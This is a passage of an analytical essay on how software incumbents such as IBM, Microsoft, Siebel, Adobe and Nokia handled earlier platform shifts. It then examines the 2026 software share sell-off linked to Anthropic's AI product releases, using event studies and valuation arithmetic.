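New PC models then had to pass through IBM's usual rounds of consultation, and came out later and at higher prices than rival machines. Compaq, which made IBM-compatible computers, beat IBM to a PC with Intel's 80386 chip. In 1987 IBM replaced its whole range with the PS/2, and expected rivals to pay to copy its heavily patented design (Haigh 2012, *The IBM PC*). IBM's mainframe managers liked the design because it would help PCs reach data on large systems, but few PC buyers needed that yet. Other manufacturers kept improving the old design, and IBM's machines became the less compatible ones.

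IBM's share of the world PC market fell from 17.9 per cent in 1989 to 13.1 per cent in 1992, according to figures from the research firm Dataquest published by Tech Monitor. A later Dataquest count, which gives lower figures, shows IBM's share falling from 10.8 per cent in 1993 to 8.5 per cent in 1994, when Compaq took the lead (The Spokesman-Review, *Compaq Computer Leads Pc Market*). The PC unit lost $965 million from 2001 to mid-2004, according to a regulatory filing cited in InternetNews' *IBM PC Unit Saw Three-Year Slide*. IBM then agreed to sell the unit to Lenovo of China, which paid $1.25 billion in cash and shares and took on $500 million of liabilities. Redmond Channel Partner's *IBM Sells PC Division to Chinese Lenovo Group Limited* (2004) put the unit's expected revenue for that year at $10 billion.

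Bresnahan and colleagues attribute IBM's decline to "diseconomies of scope", meaning that two businesses cost more to run together than apart. A firm's businesses share some assets, including its reputation, however they are organised. Mainframe customers paid for predictable upgrades and machines that didn't fail, while PC customers wanted something good enough, soon, at a low price. Anything that made IBM more attractive to one group made it less attractive to the other, and only selling the PC business would have ended the conflict. This differs from cannibalisation, because in the early 1980s the PC took almost no sales from mainframes.

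The argument about why IBM reined in its PC division is convincing. It is less clear that an independent division would have stayed ahead, since every rival could buy the same chips and operating system. Bresnahan and colleagues accept that working out what would have happened would be extremely difficult.

IBM itself came close to collapse a few years later. It lost $4.96 billion in 1992, which The Independent called the biggest annual loss any corporation had reported, and then $8 billion in a single quarter of 1993, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993). Bresnahan and colleagues argue that the threat to mainframes came mainly from makers of minicomputers and workstations rather than from the PC. A new chief executive, Louis Gerstner, turned the company towards services, and revenue grew nearly 40 per cent between 1994 and 2000, according to IBM's company history *e-business*. IBM survived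 and kept its lead in mainframes, although that lead was worth much less than before. It lost the PC market that it had largely created.

### Microsoft in browsers, phones and the cloud

By the mid-1990s Microsoft was the established firm. Its staff proposed making a web browser in April 1994, but top managers turned them down. Bill Gates, the chief executive, doubted that anyone could make much money from software for the open internet, and Microsoft was already building its own online service, MSN. Brad Silverberg, a manager, quietly kept a small group working on the idea. In April 1995 the group arranged for Gates to spend an evening exploring the web.

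A month later, Gates (1995) told staff in *The Internet Tidal Wave* that the internet was crucial to every part of the business. Netscape's browser had spread quickly, and programmers could write applications that ran inside it on any make of computer. If enough did, it would no longer matter much whether a computer ran Windows.

Microsoft set up a separate division that grew to about 4,500 people. It hastily adapted its first browser, Internet Explorer 1, from a university program, and users had little reason to choose it. When the third version came out in August 1996, Netscape's browser was only slightly better.

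Most people online already used Netscape, so Microsoft needed more than a comparable product. It required PC makers to install Internet Explorer on new machines and threatened those that shipped Netscape's browser. It also paid internet providers to distribute only Internet Explorer. AOL, the largest provider, refused money and asked for a place on the Windows desktop, which Microsoft had been reserving for MSN. Microsoft agreed, and many MSN employees quit over the following year.

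These tactics won the browser war, but other incumbents can't safely copy them. Bresnahan and colleagues conclude that Microsoft's late start left it "no legal way to win the browser war", and in 2001 a US appeals court upheld a finding that the company had illegally protected its Windows monopoly.

The conflict inside Microsoft resembled IBM's but started sooner. The browser team needed its product to run on every computer, including Macs and machines with old versions of Windows. The Windows managers wanted it to run only on the newest version, so that customers would have a reason to upgrade. While Netscape was a threat, senior management sided with the browser team. Once the threat had passed, they put the browser under the Windows division, and many of the people who had pushed for the internet left.

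It would be harsh to call that a mistake, because Microsoft was protecting Windows and Office, two of the most profitable products any company had ever sold. It kept its old market and won the browser market, but this left other companies to build the leading search engines, online shops and social networks. Microsoft had only a small part in those businesses.

Microsoft's attempt at phones went worse. It had sold mobile phone software for years before Apple's iPhone arrived in 2007, but its later system, Windows Phone, never attracted many buyers. In 2014 it took over Nokia's phone business for a reported $7.2 billion. In July 2015 it wrote off about $7.6 billion on the purchase and announced up to 7,800 job cuts, mostly in phones (Microsoft, 2015). Bekker (2015) notes in *Microsoft Laying Off 7,800, Taking $7.6B Charge on Phone Business* that the write-off was about 5 per cent larger than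 the price. Microsoft had already laid off 12,500 former Nokia employees the year before, according to AnandTech's *Microsoft announces mobile restructuring with up to 7800 job cuts*. Satya Nadella, by then chief executive, told staff in an email that Microsoft would no longer try to grow "a standalone phone business", as quoted in TelecomTV's *Microsoft announces restructuring of phone hardware business*. The rest of the company was healthy enough to absorb the loss.

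Microsoft was late again in cloud computing, but it did extremely well and survived the shift in all three senses. Amazon began renting computing power over the internet in 2006, and Microsoft opened its own service, Azure, to paying customers in 2010. In its financial year to June 2026, Microsoft's revenue was more than $331 billion, including over $214 billion from cloud products, of which Azure alone brought in more than $100 billion. In the last quarter of that year, according to Microsoft (2026), Azure's revenue rose 43 per cent while revenue from devices and from Windows sold to PC makers fell 7 per cent.

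The most plausible reason for the difference is who the customers were. Companies that wanted to rent computing power were often already running Microsoft's server software and dealing with its salespeople, so its reputation helped sell the new service. With phones, a long record in office software mattered little, and buyers wanted the apps that were already on the iPhone and Google's Android. Bresnahan and colleagues mention other smooth entries, such as IBM's into software services and Microsoft's into gaming, where the old and new businesses could share assets with little conflict. But it is easier to see that an asset suited a new market after the firm has succeeded there.

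### Siebel and the rise of Salesforce

Siebel Systems sold CRM programs that large companies installed on their own computers. Thomas Siebel, a former Oracle salesman, founded it in 1993, and its revenue reached about $2.05 billion in 2001. Salesforce, which former Oracle executive Marc Benioff co-founded in 1999, rented a simpler program to customers through the web browser. Siebel kept selling mainly installed software and did not launch its own rented version, CRM OnDemand, until 2003.

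By 2004 Siebel's revenue had fallen to $1.32 billion (Information Age, 2005). In September 2005 Oracle agreed to buy the company for $5.85 billion, or $3.61 billion net of Siebel's cash (Oracle, 2005). Oracle gained 4,000 corporate customers and 3.4 million users. The Associated Press described Siebel as a once rapidly growing company that had been struggling for three years (*Oracle to acquire Siebel Systems for $5.85 billion in cash, stock*, News On 6, 2005).

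Salesforce's rise explains only part of Siebel's decline, although people often tell this as the story of a newcomer destroying the market leader. Siebel's annual revenue fell by about $730 million in three years. Salesforce's revenue in its financial year to January 2005 was $176 million, so even if all of it had come from former Siebel customers, it would explain less than a quarter of the fall. Companies had cut their spending on software after the dot-com crash, and Siebel was also losing ground to SAP, a much larger German vendor. MHL News' *Oracle acquires Siebel Systems* (2005) named both SAP and Salesforce as firms taking over a niche that Siebel had once dominated.

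Salesforce may have hurt Siebel in ways that revenue figures don't show. A customer with a cheaper alternative can delay an upgrade or demand a discount without switching. Siebel's late move to offer a rented version of its software also gave customers a reason to wait. But there is no good way to separate these effects from the slump.

Siebel did not survive in any of the three senses, because it lost its independence and its lead in CRM and never led in rented software. It is less clear whether the threat was existential, because Siebel had $2.24 billion in cash and was not selling itself in distress. Its shareholders got paid, and its customers still had a supplier.

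Investors could easily have missed the threat Salesforce posed to Siebel. In 2001 Siebel was by far the larger company, and Salesforce's first customers were mostly smaller firms that Siebel did not depend on.

### Adobe gives up the licence

Adobe used to sell its professional design programs, including Photoshop and Illustrator, in a bundle called Creative Suite. Customers bought a licence and could use that version for as long as they liked. The fullest edition cost about $2,600. Many customers skipped one or two upgrades, so Adobe's income rose and fell with each release.

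In 2012 Adobe began offering its programs by subscription, as Creative Cloud, at about $50 a month on a one-year plan. In May 2013 it announced that it would stop developing new versions for sale under a permanent licence. Tens of thousands of people signed a petition against the change. Many were freelancers or ran small studios, and did not want to keep paying for programs they were used to owning.

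The change to subscriptions hurt Adobe in the short run. A new customer who would have paid $2,600 at once now paid about $600 in the first year, so Adobe needed more than four years to receive as much. Accounting rules widened the gap, because Adobe could count most of a licence's price as revenue immediately but had to spread a subscription over its term.

| Adobe's financial year | Revenue | Net profit |
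|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $4.40 billion | $833 million |
| 2013 | $4.06 billion | $290 million |
| 2014 | $4.15 billion | $268 million |
| 2015 | $4.80 billion | $630 million |
| 2016 | $5.85 billion | $1.17 billion |

Adobe's profit fell by about two-thirds and did not pass its old level until 2016. The company had warned investors that revenue would dip and asked them to judge it by subscriptions. Creative Cloud had about 1.4 million subscribers at the end of Adobe's 2013 financial year and about 3.5 million a year later. Adobe's shares rose by more than half during 2013, even as profit fell.

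Adobe is the only one of these five firms that deliberately replaced its main source of income while it was still strong, and it survived in all three senses. Software executives who want to move from per-seat pricing to usage or outcome pricing have an obvious reason to cite Adobe.

But Adobe faced an unusually easy version of the problem. It was changing how customers paid for Photoshop, and they still needed Photoshop. No newcomer was offering an equivalent on better terms, and designers had years of files and training tied up in Adobe's programs. Once Adobe stopped selling new licences, a dissatisfied customer could keep using the old version or subscribe. The bundle also stayed profitable to supply, because one more subscriber cost Adobe very little. A help-desk vendor that moves to outcome pricing has to compete with other sellers of agents at the same time, and it pays for computing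 whenever its agent runs. Adobe could choose its moment, and a vendor whose customers are already cutting seats may not be able to. (Adobe's own position in 2025 and 2026 is a different matter.)

### Nokia and the burning platform

Nokia was the world's largest maker of mobile phones when Apple launched the iPhone in 2007. Its share of the smartphone market was still 47 per cent in 2009 but dropped to 38 per cent by the end of 2010, according to figures from the research firm IDC in The Independent's *Forget the spin, we're doomed*. Nokia appointed Stephen Elop, a Microsoft executive, as chief executive in autumn 2010.

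In February 2011 Nokia's chief executive, Stephen Elop, sent staff a memo about a man on a burning oil platform who must choose between the flames and a jump into freezing water. He wrote that Nokia was in the same position and admitted that "we poured gasoline on our own burning platform." The memo was a blunt and mostly accurate account of how Apple and Google had overtaken the company.

In February 2011 Nokia's chief executive, Stephen Elop, announced that the company would drop its own smartphone system, Symbian, and use Microsoft's Windows Phone. The first Nokia phones with Microsoft's software did not appear until October, as MIT Technology Review's *Nokia's Stephen Elop Speaks* (2011) reported. For eight months Nokia was asking shops and phone networks to stock phones running a system it had promised to abandon. It sold about 77 million smartphones in 2011 and 35 million in 2012, while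 the market was growing fast. In September 2013 it agreed to sell the phone business to Microsoft, which wrote off the purchase less than two years later.

Critics have long argued that Nokia should have chosen Android in early 2011. That might have worked, as Samsung became the largest smartphone maker with Android, but LG also chose it and closed its phone business in 2021. Nokia's realistic options may all have been poor.

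Nokia still exists as a maker of telecoms network equipment, but it lost its old phone market and did not gain a place in the new one. Its sales were €42.4 billion in 2010 and €12.7 billion in 2014, by which time it had left the phone business.

### Two memos

In their memos, chief executives Gates and Elop both admitted that their companies had been slow, named the rivals that had got ahead and demanded a change of direction. The 1995 Blog's *25 years on, Bill Gates' Internet Tidal Wave memo* (2020) quotes Gates as writing that Microsoft had to "match and beat" Netscape's products. Elop's memo was, if anything, more urgent, and someone who had read only the two memos would have struggled to tell which company would fare better.

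Microsoft and Nokia were in very different positions. When Gates wrote, Windows had roughly 100 million users, and perhaps 4 to 6 million people were on any wide-area network. Most future browser users had yet to choose a browser, and Microsoft controlled the machines on which they would choose one. By the time Elop wrote, Apple had been selling iPhones for more than three years, and developers were already writing apps for Apple's and Google's phone platforms. Nokia's great strengths in manufacturing and in its relations with phone networks could not bring those developers back.

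Gates's 1995 "tidal wave" memo changed Microsoft less than its fame implies, since the Windows managers were in charge of the browser again within a few years. Executives still treat it as a model. In 2023 Nadella invoked it as Microsoft pushed into AI, according to Fortune's *By invoking the legendary 1995 tidal wave memo, Microsoft boss Satya Nadella* (2023).

The two memos show that a clear warning from the top can come before either success or failure, so an urgent memo about AI from a software firm's chief executive is poor evidence that the firm will survive. Two memos are too few to show that such warnings are useless, and a chief executive who never gives one will probably do worse.

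### Why famous cases mislead

Suppose 100 vendors face a new technology. At 60 of them the chief executive sends an alarmed memo and reorganises the company, and at the other 40 nothing much happens. Suppose also that the memo makes no difference and one firm in five survives either way. A business writer who studies the 20 survivors will find that 12 had a chief executive who raised the alarm, and may recommend doing the same. The writer may miss that 48 of the 80 failures, also 60%, had one too, because failed companies' memos are rarely reprinted.

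Selection bias arises when someone picks cases by their outcome and then looks for a cause among them. It affected the 77 examples that Christensen and Raynor chose to illustrate their theory. It also affects the five firms here, because all of them are large and famous, with well-known outcomes. Small software vendors that faded away probably have no written histories.

Hindsight also distorts these histories, because people who know that a firm succeeded tend to describe its managers as far-sighted. Bresnahan and colleagues warn against treating the most recently successful firm as the best organised. They argue that IBM in the early 1980s and Microsoft in the 1990s were both excellently managed, and that each was organised for the market it already led. They chose the pair partly because the records were good. For example, Microsoft's internal emails became public through the antitrust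 case. Those records make their account of how the conflicts unfolded unusually reliable, but two cases can't show how often such conflicts cause a firm to fail.

Judgments of how a company handled a platform shift also depend on when they are made. A writer in 1984 would have praised IBM's separate PC unit as a model, but by 1994 it was a cautionary tale. When Bresnahan and colleagues published their study in 2012, they considered Microsoft's future in the internet age unclear, even though Azure had been on sale for two years. In 2026, Microsoft earns most of its revenue from the cloud, so a writer will naturally look for the origins of that success in decisions that seemed unimpressive at the time.

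Even the number of survivors depends on the definition:

| Firm and shift | Firm still exists | Kept its old market | Leading place in the new market |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, personal computers | Yes | Yes, at much lower value | Won it, then lost it |
| Microsoft, internet | Yes | Yes | In browsers for some years, but not in search or online retail |
| Microsoft, phones | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft, cloud | Yes | Yes | Yes |
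| Siebel, rented software | No | No | No |
| Adobe, subscriptions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nokia, smartphones | Yes | No | No |

The table can support either optimism or pessimism about software incumbents. Four of the five firms still exist, but only Adobe and Microsoft hold a leading place in a market that one of these shifts created, and Microsoft needed several attempts.

Histories are more useful for testing claims that something always happens, because one good counterexample is enough to disprove them. IBM and Microsoft both saw the change early enough to build competitive products, so failing to notice can't be the only reason incumbents lose. Software vendors can also look for internal conflicts like theirs. A vendor of payroll programs depends on its reputation for getting people's pay right. If it sells an AI agent that sometimes makes mistakes, the managers of the payroll business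 will have the same complaint that IBM's mainframe managers had about the PCjr. Salespeople who earn commission on seats may resent an agent that reduces the number of seats customers need, much as IBM's salespeople resented Sears.

### How AI differs from the earlier shifts

The companies that supply software vendors with AI models also sell assistants to the vendors' customers. Three of the five histories contain something similar. IBM bought its PC operating system from Microsoft, which also supplied it to IBM's rivals and ended up controlling the standard for PCs. Most of Siebel's customers ran its programs on Oracle's database before Oracle bought Siebel. Nokia gave up its own smartphone operating system for Microsoft's, then sold Microsoft its phone business.

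These suppliers gained their advantage in different ways, and only the IBM case is a close parallel to AI. Microsoft had power over PC makers because customers owned programs that ran only on its system. A software vendor can replace one company's model with another's much more easily than PC makers could replace Microsoft's system, as long as several providers offer models of similar quality. IBM lacked that protection. But Microsoft was tiny when IBM approached it, while the leading model providers are already larger than most of the vendors they supply and can sell directly to office workers from the start. Some incumbents may also benefit from a model provider's success. Microsoft's results for the quarter to June 2026 included a $3.2 billion gain on its stake in Anthropic, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft reports strong Q4 as Azure crosses $100 billion, revenue rises 18%*.

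The earlier shifts also brought in more users. Cheap PCs put computers on desks that had never had one. The browser threatened Microsoft but also helped it, because people bought new PCs to get online and most of them ran Windows. Smartphones reached people who had never owned a computer. An incumbent could therefore lose share in these markets and still sell more. AI may bring in new users too, but it can also cut the number of seats each customer needs.

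None of the five firms had to worry much about customers making the product themselves. A company unhappy with Siebel in 2003 could switch to SAP or Salesforce, or stay, but writing its own CRM system would have taken a large team and several years. Coding agents have made it realistic for companies to write their own software, at least for small tools.

Being behind in the basic technology is a smaller handicap for incumbents in AI than it was in the shifts to the web and smartphones. Microsoft, which was behind in browsers in 1995, needed about two and a half years and thousands of people to match Netscape's, and Nokia never caught up with the iPhone. A software vendor can rent a leading AI model the day it comes out, on much the same terms as the start-up trying to replace it. But every competitor has the same access, including the customer's own staff, so more depends on complementary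 assets such as reputation and distribution, the assets IBM's divisions fought over.

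## What share prices showed in the 2026 software sell-off

A share is a claim on a firm's future profits, so its price reflects what investors expect those profits to be, and it responds to news within minutes. S&P's index of software and services companies lost about a quarter of its value early in 2026 but was above its starting level by October, while some large vendors stayed far below theirs.

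### From Cowork to the April low

Anthropic released Cowork on 12 January. On Friday 30 January it added 11 plugins, which are packages of instructions and tools that each fit Cowork to one kind of job, such as sales, marketing, financial analysis or legal review. One helped users write more plugins. According to *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, independent developers soon wrote plugins that did the work of existing business software.

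On Tuesday 3 February, S&P's index fell 4 per cent, a loss of more than $285 billion, and JPMorgan's software index fell 7 per cent. Some of the worst losses were at companies that sell information rather than software. Thomson Reuters, which earns much of its revenue from lawyers, fell 18 per cent that day, according to ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall*. The advertising groups Omnicom and Publicis fell 11 and 9 per cent that week.

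On 5 February Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, a model that could coordinate teams of agents. Shares in FactSet, which sells financial data, fell 10 per cent. Gartner, a firm that advises companies on technology, thought investors were overreacting. Its analysts wrote that Anthropic's Cowork could disrupt individual tasks but would not replace the applications that run critical operations (Nolan, *Anthropic's Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff*, 2026).

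On 20 February Anthropic released Claude Code Security, which looks for weaknesses in software and proposes repairs, and shares in security companies fell. Four days later it announced that Cowork would connect to products from Salesforce, Intuit, Docusign, FactSet and others, instead of working around them. Software shares jumped but did not make up their earlier losses. S&P's index had dropped 25 per cent between 12 January and 23 February. It reached its low in April, more than 26 per cent below its late-January level, according to Jose's Reuters report, *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* (2026).

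The dates only loosely support the usual explanation that Anthropic's releases caused the falls. ITPro counted six falling sessions in a row in the first week of February. Since a trading week has five days, the run must have begun by 30 January, before investors had a full day to react to the plugins. ServiceNow had reported its results on 28 January. The plugins were also available throughout Monday 2 February, but the plunge came on Tuesday. A portfolio manager told Reuters that sometimes "the market just shoots first and asks questions later." Anthropic itself had presented the plugins as a fairly minor update.

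### The recovery and the firms it left out

The iShares Expanded Tech-Software Sector ETF (ticker IGV), a fund that holds shares in many North American software firms, is a convenient way to follow the rest of the year. *Everyone Declared Software Dead in April* (Ehsan, 2026) gives its October price and its gains since April and since January, from which the April price and the January starting price can be calculated. The June price comes from FinancialContent's *iShares S&P Software Index Fund* and the August price from 24/7 Wall St.'s *IGV Archives*.

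| Date in 2026 | Price of IGV | Change since the start of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 13 April | about $79 | −26% |
| 30 June | $90.21 | −15% |
| 26 August | $101.85 | −4% |
| 12 October | $111.31 | +5% |

The climb was uneven. On Friday 12 June the fund was heading for a ninth straight daily loss, which would have been its longest losing run since 2006, and had fallen more than 16 per cent during the run, according to 杨's *软件股迈向二十年来最长连跌，AI扰动之忧再度来袭* (2026). Adobe fell 7.7 per cent that day after announcing that its finance chief was leaving. Good company results and new partnerships with AI developers supported the recovery that began in late June. Even on 26 August, with the fund near its starting price, Intuit fell 12 per cent.

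By 6 October, S&P's index was at its highest level since November 2025. Analysts told Reuters that fears of the "SaaSpocalypse" were greater than the evidence justified, though one expected the real test to come in the second half of 2027, when more data centres could make AI coding a bigger threat.

In the autumn, bad news hit particular firms. ServiceNow dropped 19 per cent after a cautious forecast in late October, according to AktienCheck's *Salesforce Aktie* (2026); the loss of about a third mentioned earlier covers a full week. Salesforce fell 6 per cent at the same time, though it had announced nothing. On 17 November it lost another 9.45 per cent, again with no news of its own, while IGV lost 3.3 per cent. AktienCheck reports two explanations for that day: a series of outages at technology companies, and fund managers selling software shares to make room for Anthropic's stock market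 listing. A weak forecast pushed Salesforce down again on 2 December, as Wheatley reported in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* (2026).

The software sector ended November only slightly lower than it had started the year, and ahead of chip makers, whose shares had crashed that month. Performance varied enormously between individual companies. The Salesforce figure below comes from *Salesforce's Revenue Grew 13%, but Its Stock Is Down 30% This Year* (Lange, 2026), and the ServiceNow figure comes from AktienCheck. The others come from *أسهم شركات البرمجيات تنجو من تراجع الذكاء الاصطناعي* (هيربرت, 2026), an Arabic translation of a Financial Times article.

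| Shares | Change in 2026 | Measured up to |
|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks (security) | +89% | late November |
| CrowdStrike (security) | +72% | late November |
| S&P 500 software companies together | slightly down | late November |
| Salesforce | −30% | 4 December |
| Adobe | down more than 30% | late November |
| ServiceNow | −43% | 20 November |
| Intuit | −58% | late November |

In February, investors sold shares in security companies because an AI tool could do some of the companies' work. By November, an analyst quoted in MarketWatch's *Salesforce earnings will give a status check* (2026) described security software as a "critical requirement for AI adoption", and in early December security funds reached record highs. The funds' last jump came after eight technology companies urged a faster switch to encryption that quantum computers cannot break (Yardeni, *US SECTORS CALL*, 2026).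 Investors' first guess about who would suffer was therefore wrong for at least one large group of firms, which is a good reason to be careful with their later guesses, including the pessimistic ones about Intuit and ServiceNow.

### Why the losses range from $285 billion to $2 trillion

Reports of the sell-off gave very different totals, mainly because they counted different companies over different periods.

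| Reported loss | Which shares | Period |
|---|---|---|
| More than $285 billion | S&P's software and services index | One day, 3 February |
| $830 billion | The same index | Six trading days to early February |
| About $1 trillion | Software, legal, financial data and other firms worldwide | The first week of February |
| About $2 trillion | Software companies | About a year |

If 4 per cent of the index was worth $285 billion, the whole index was worth about $7 trillion, and $830 billion was about 12 per cent of it. ITPro reports the $830 billion alongside a fall of "nearly 5%", but that percentage must cover a shorter period. *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't* (Henriques et al., 2026), a commentary published on 26 August, takes the $2 trillion figure from an article of 10 February. Much of the loss had reversed by late August, and in October IGV was less than 1 per cent below its price a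 year earlier.

The size of the reported fall also depends on which companies are counted and how they are weighted. Large companies count for more in S&P's index, so a steady Microsoft share price can hide steep falls among smaller vendors. At one point in the year, the venture investor Tunguz (2026) calculated that the median SaaS share was down 14 to 17 per cent, while HubSpot was down 57 per cent and Atlassian 54 per cent.

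These sums are losses in market value, which is the latest share price multiplied by the number of shares. A few sellers can therefore reduce a firm's market value by billions without the firm losing any cash or subscriptions. A low share price still harms a vendor indirectly, by making it more expensive to pay staff in shares and buy other companies.

### What an event study can measure

Researchers use event studies to separate the effect of one piece of news from everything else that moves a share price. They measure how a firm's shares usually move with a benchmark, such as the stock market. If the shares typically move 1.2 per cent for each 1 per cent that the market moves, and the market falls 2 per cent on the day of the news, the researchers expect the shares to fall 2.4 per cent. If the shares fall 8 per cent instead, the difference, −5.6 per cent, is the abnormal return. Adding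 up the abnormal returns for several days around the news allows for leaks beforehand and slow reactions afterwards.

In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) applied this method to Anthropic's announcements about modernising old software. Many banks and insurers still run systems in COBOL, a programming language from the 1950s, and pay other companies to maintain or replace them. An agent that could rewrite those systems cheaply would threaten the service companies' income and should, if anything, save the banks money.

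Gong's sample had 31 firms. Eight, including IBM and Accenture, sell services for old systems, and 16 are banks, insurers and payment companies that may depend on such systems. The other seven are Microsoft, Amazon, ServiceNow, Salesforce, Adobe, Intuit and Snowflake, and Gong used their average return as the benchmark. The table gives the average abnormal return over the three days from the day before each event to the day after.

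| Event in 2026 | Service companies | Banks, insurers and payment companies |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January: Anthropic announcement about service delivery | −2.2% | −1.0% |
| 24 February: market reaction to AI code modernisation | −6.4% | −2.6% |
| 5 March: Anthropic report on AI and jobs | 0.0% | −3.1% |

The largest figure, −6.4 per cent, mostly reflects 23 February, when the television channel CNBC covered the subject. The service companies' loss counted from 24 February was only 0.9 per cent. Investors seem to have reacted to the coverage, though Anthropic had already been publicising the idea.

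The results for banks and insurers fit the theory less well. Their shares fell relative to the benchmark in all three periods, even though cheaper modernisation should have helped them. Gong suggests that by March investors had begun to think about the cost of reorganising. That is possible, but Gong proposed this explanation after seeing the results. Gong also scored each firm by how often its filings mentioned terms such as COBOL and mainframes, but the score was a poor predictor of which shares fell. Selling modernisation services was a better predictor, associated with a difference of about 2.6 percentage points, though this result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

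The study shows little about how far SaaS companies' shares fell, because its benchmark includes Salesforce, ServiceNow, Adobe and Intuit. If these four and the rest of the sample had all lost 10 per cent on the same day, Gong would have recorded abnormal returns near zero. Anthropic's news also affected the benchmark, since the partnerships of 24 February included Salesforce and Intuit. The margins of error are also probably too small, because the study counts eight companies that received the same news on the same day as eight separate pieces of evidence.

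Gong fairly describes the exercise as exploratory. A study of Cowork's effect on software vendors would need a benchmark that excludes them, and would still have trouble separating the effect of the plugins from that of company results published the same week. Even a perfect event study measures only what investors believed. For example, an event study of security companies around 20 February might have found a large negative effect from a product that did no obvious harm to their business.

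### How small a change can explain a 25 per cent fall

A simple formula for the value of a firm shows how much of a price depends on the distant future:

value = next year's cash flow ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

The discount rate is the yearly return investors demand for holding the shares. The growth rate is how fast they expect the firm's cash flow to grow in the long run, and the formula assumes this rate lasts forever.

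If investors demand a 9 per cent return and expect cash flow to grow 4 per cent a year indefinitely, a vendor with no debt that will generate $1 billion in cash next year is worth $1 billion ÷ 0.05, or $20 billion. If its shares then fall 25 per cent, to a total value of $15 billion, and investors still demand 9 per cent, the gap between the two rates must have widened from 5 percentage points to about 6.7. Expected growth has therefore dropped from 4 per cent to about 2.3 per cent. At that rate, the vendor's cash flow would still grow by almost 60 per cent over 20 years, instead of more than doubling.

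If investors were sure that the vendor would grow at 4 per cent for ten years and then close, it would be worth about $7.5 billion, a fall of over 60 per cent. But they are never sure, so the price is an average over the possibilities. A 40 per cent chance of closure in ten years, combined with a 60 per cent chance that nothing changes, also gives a value of $15 billion. A 25 per cent fall is therefore consistent with either a mild slowdown that everyone expects or a serious danger that most investors think the firm will escape. In mid-November, 56 analysts disagreed widely about Salesforce, with price targets ranging from $165 to $475.

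Salesforce's share price in early December implied a bleaker outlook than the one in the example. According to Lange, the shares were trading at about 11 times the profit expected over the coming year. If profit roughly equals cash flow and investors demand a 9 per cent return, that price implies that profit will never grow. Companies' profit forecasts often leave out the cost of paying staff in shares, so the true multiple is probably higher and the implied growth a little above zero. Still, Salesforce's revenue had just grown 13 per cent, and investors were valuing the company as if its growth would soon almost stop.

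If investors had expected Intuit's cash flow to grow by 4 per cent a year, as in the example, the 58 per cent fall in its share price would imply that they now expect cash flow to shrink by about 3 per cent a year and halve in about 24 years. They probably expected much faster growth than that, so they may still expect some. But a fall that size is hard to explain by a mild slowdown.

The model providers' valuations depend even more on the distant future than the software vendors' do, and are at least as sensitive to assumptions. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) estimated what OpenAI and Anthropic must earn to justify their 2026 fundraising valuations, using a more detailed formula with the same gap between discount rate and growth. About three quarters of their value came from cash flows more than ten years away. The discount rate mattered more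 than the profit margin. Lowering the rate from 15 to 10 per cent cut the revenue OpenAI would need in year ten from $1.32 trillion to $571 billion, while raising its eventual cash margin from 25 to 40 per cent cut it only to $797 billion.

### Other explanations for the fall

Interest rates may have held software share prices down somewhat, but they can't have been the main cause of the fall. Small changes in the discount rate can move prices a lot: in the example, raising the rate that investors demand from 9 to 10 per cent cuts the vendor's value by 17 per cent with no change in its business. But *Enterprise Software Stocks Rally as Tech Tape Slides* (Moadel, 2026) reports that software shares rose on 23 September, the day yields on long-term US government bonds reached their highest level in nearly two decades. Yields were therefore higher in September than during the spring sell-off,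 yet software shares had recovered most of their losses.

Software shares may have been too expensive in January, but the evidence is mixed. In March, when prices were near their low, analysts still expected the sector's profits to grow 13.8 per cent in 2026, so the fall came from investors paying less for each dollar of expected profit. By October analysts expected growth of 20.6 per cent, which raised expected profits by only about 6 per cent, while IGV had gained 41 per cent since April. Ehsan was therefore probably right that most of the rally came from higher valuations, and that one season of weak forecasts could undo it.

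However, if high prices had been the whole problem, the most expensive shares, which usually belong to fast-growing firms, should have fallen furthest. Tunguz found instead that companies growing by more than 20 per cent a year had risen, while slower ones had fallen. By October, investors were also paying roughly January's prices again.

The same comparison supports slowing growth as an explanation, especially for Adobe and Salesforce, which Tunguz lists as growing by less than 10 per cent. Salesforce's recent falls also followed slower growth and weaker cash flow, according to Lange. A mature vendor would be worth less than a young one even without AI agents. But this explanation overlaps with the AI one, because losing seats to AI would also slow growth. Slow growth can't explain why Salesforce fell on days when ServiceNow or Anthropic had made an announcement and Salesforce had not.

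Tunguz compares the episode with February 2016, when weak forecasts sent LinkedIn down 43 per cent and Tableau, which sells data analysis software, down 49 per cent in one day. That sell-off reversed within weeks. Tunguz thinks investors were questioning the price of software then, whereas in 2026 they doubted that customers would need it. The 2026 recovery took months and left out several of the best-known vendors, so the comparison is only partly reassuring.

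Short sellers may have made the swings bigger. They borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. Heavy short selling can deepen a fall, and a rush to buy the shares back can speed up a recovery. According to هيربرت, the favourite trade of hedge funds earlier in the year was to hold more chip shares and fewer software shares than the standard indices do. Holding fewer shares isn't short selling, but it has a similar effect when many funds do it and then change their minds. Ehsan's *Investors Pulled $700 Million From IGV Hours Before Snowflake Reignited Software* (2026) reports that ordinary investors withdrew $700 million from IGV in one session in early September, hours before good results from the data company Snowflake lifted the sector. Crowded trades like these can explain why prices moved so far and so fast, but they don't explain why the funds chose software,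 and the most likely reason for that is still AI.

### What lenders would notice

Shareholders lose if a firm's growth slows from 4 to 2.3 per cent, but lenders lose only if the firm can't pay them. The interest rates that software firms have to offer on their bonds and loans are therefore a better measure of the threat to their survival than their share prices. This is particularly true for smaller vendors with a lot of debt, which a few bad years of renewals could push into default.

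Credit ratings are a cruder guide because they are an agency's opinion, not a market price. In early November the rating agency S&P lowered Salesforce from A+ to A, according to AktienCheck. That is still five steps above the highest "junk" grade. S&P cited the company's acquisitions and payouts to shareholders, which are choices about how to spend cash that Salesforce was still earning.

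## What customers do: buying software or building it

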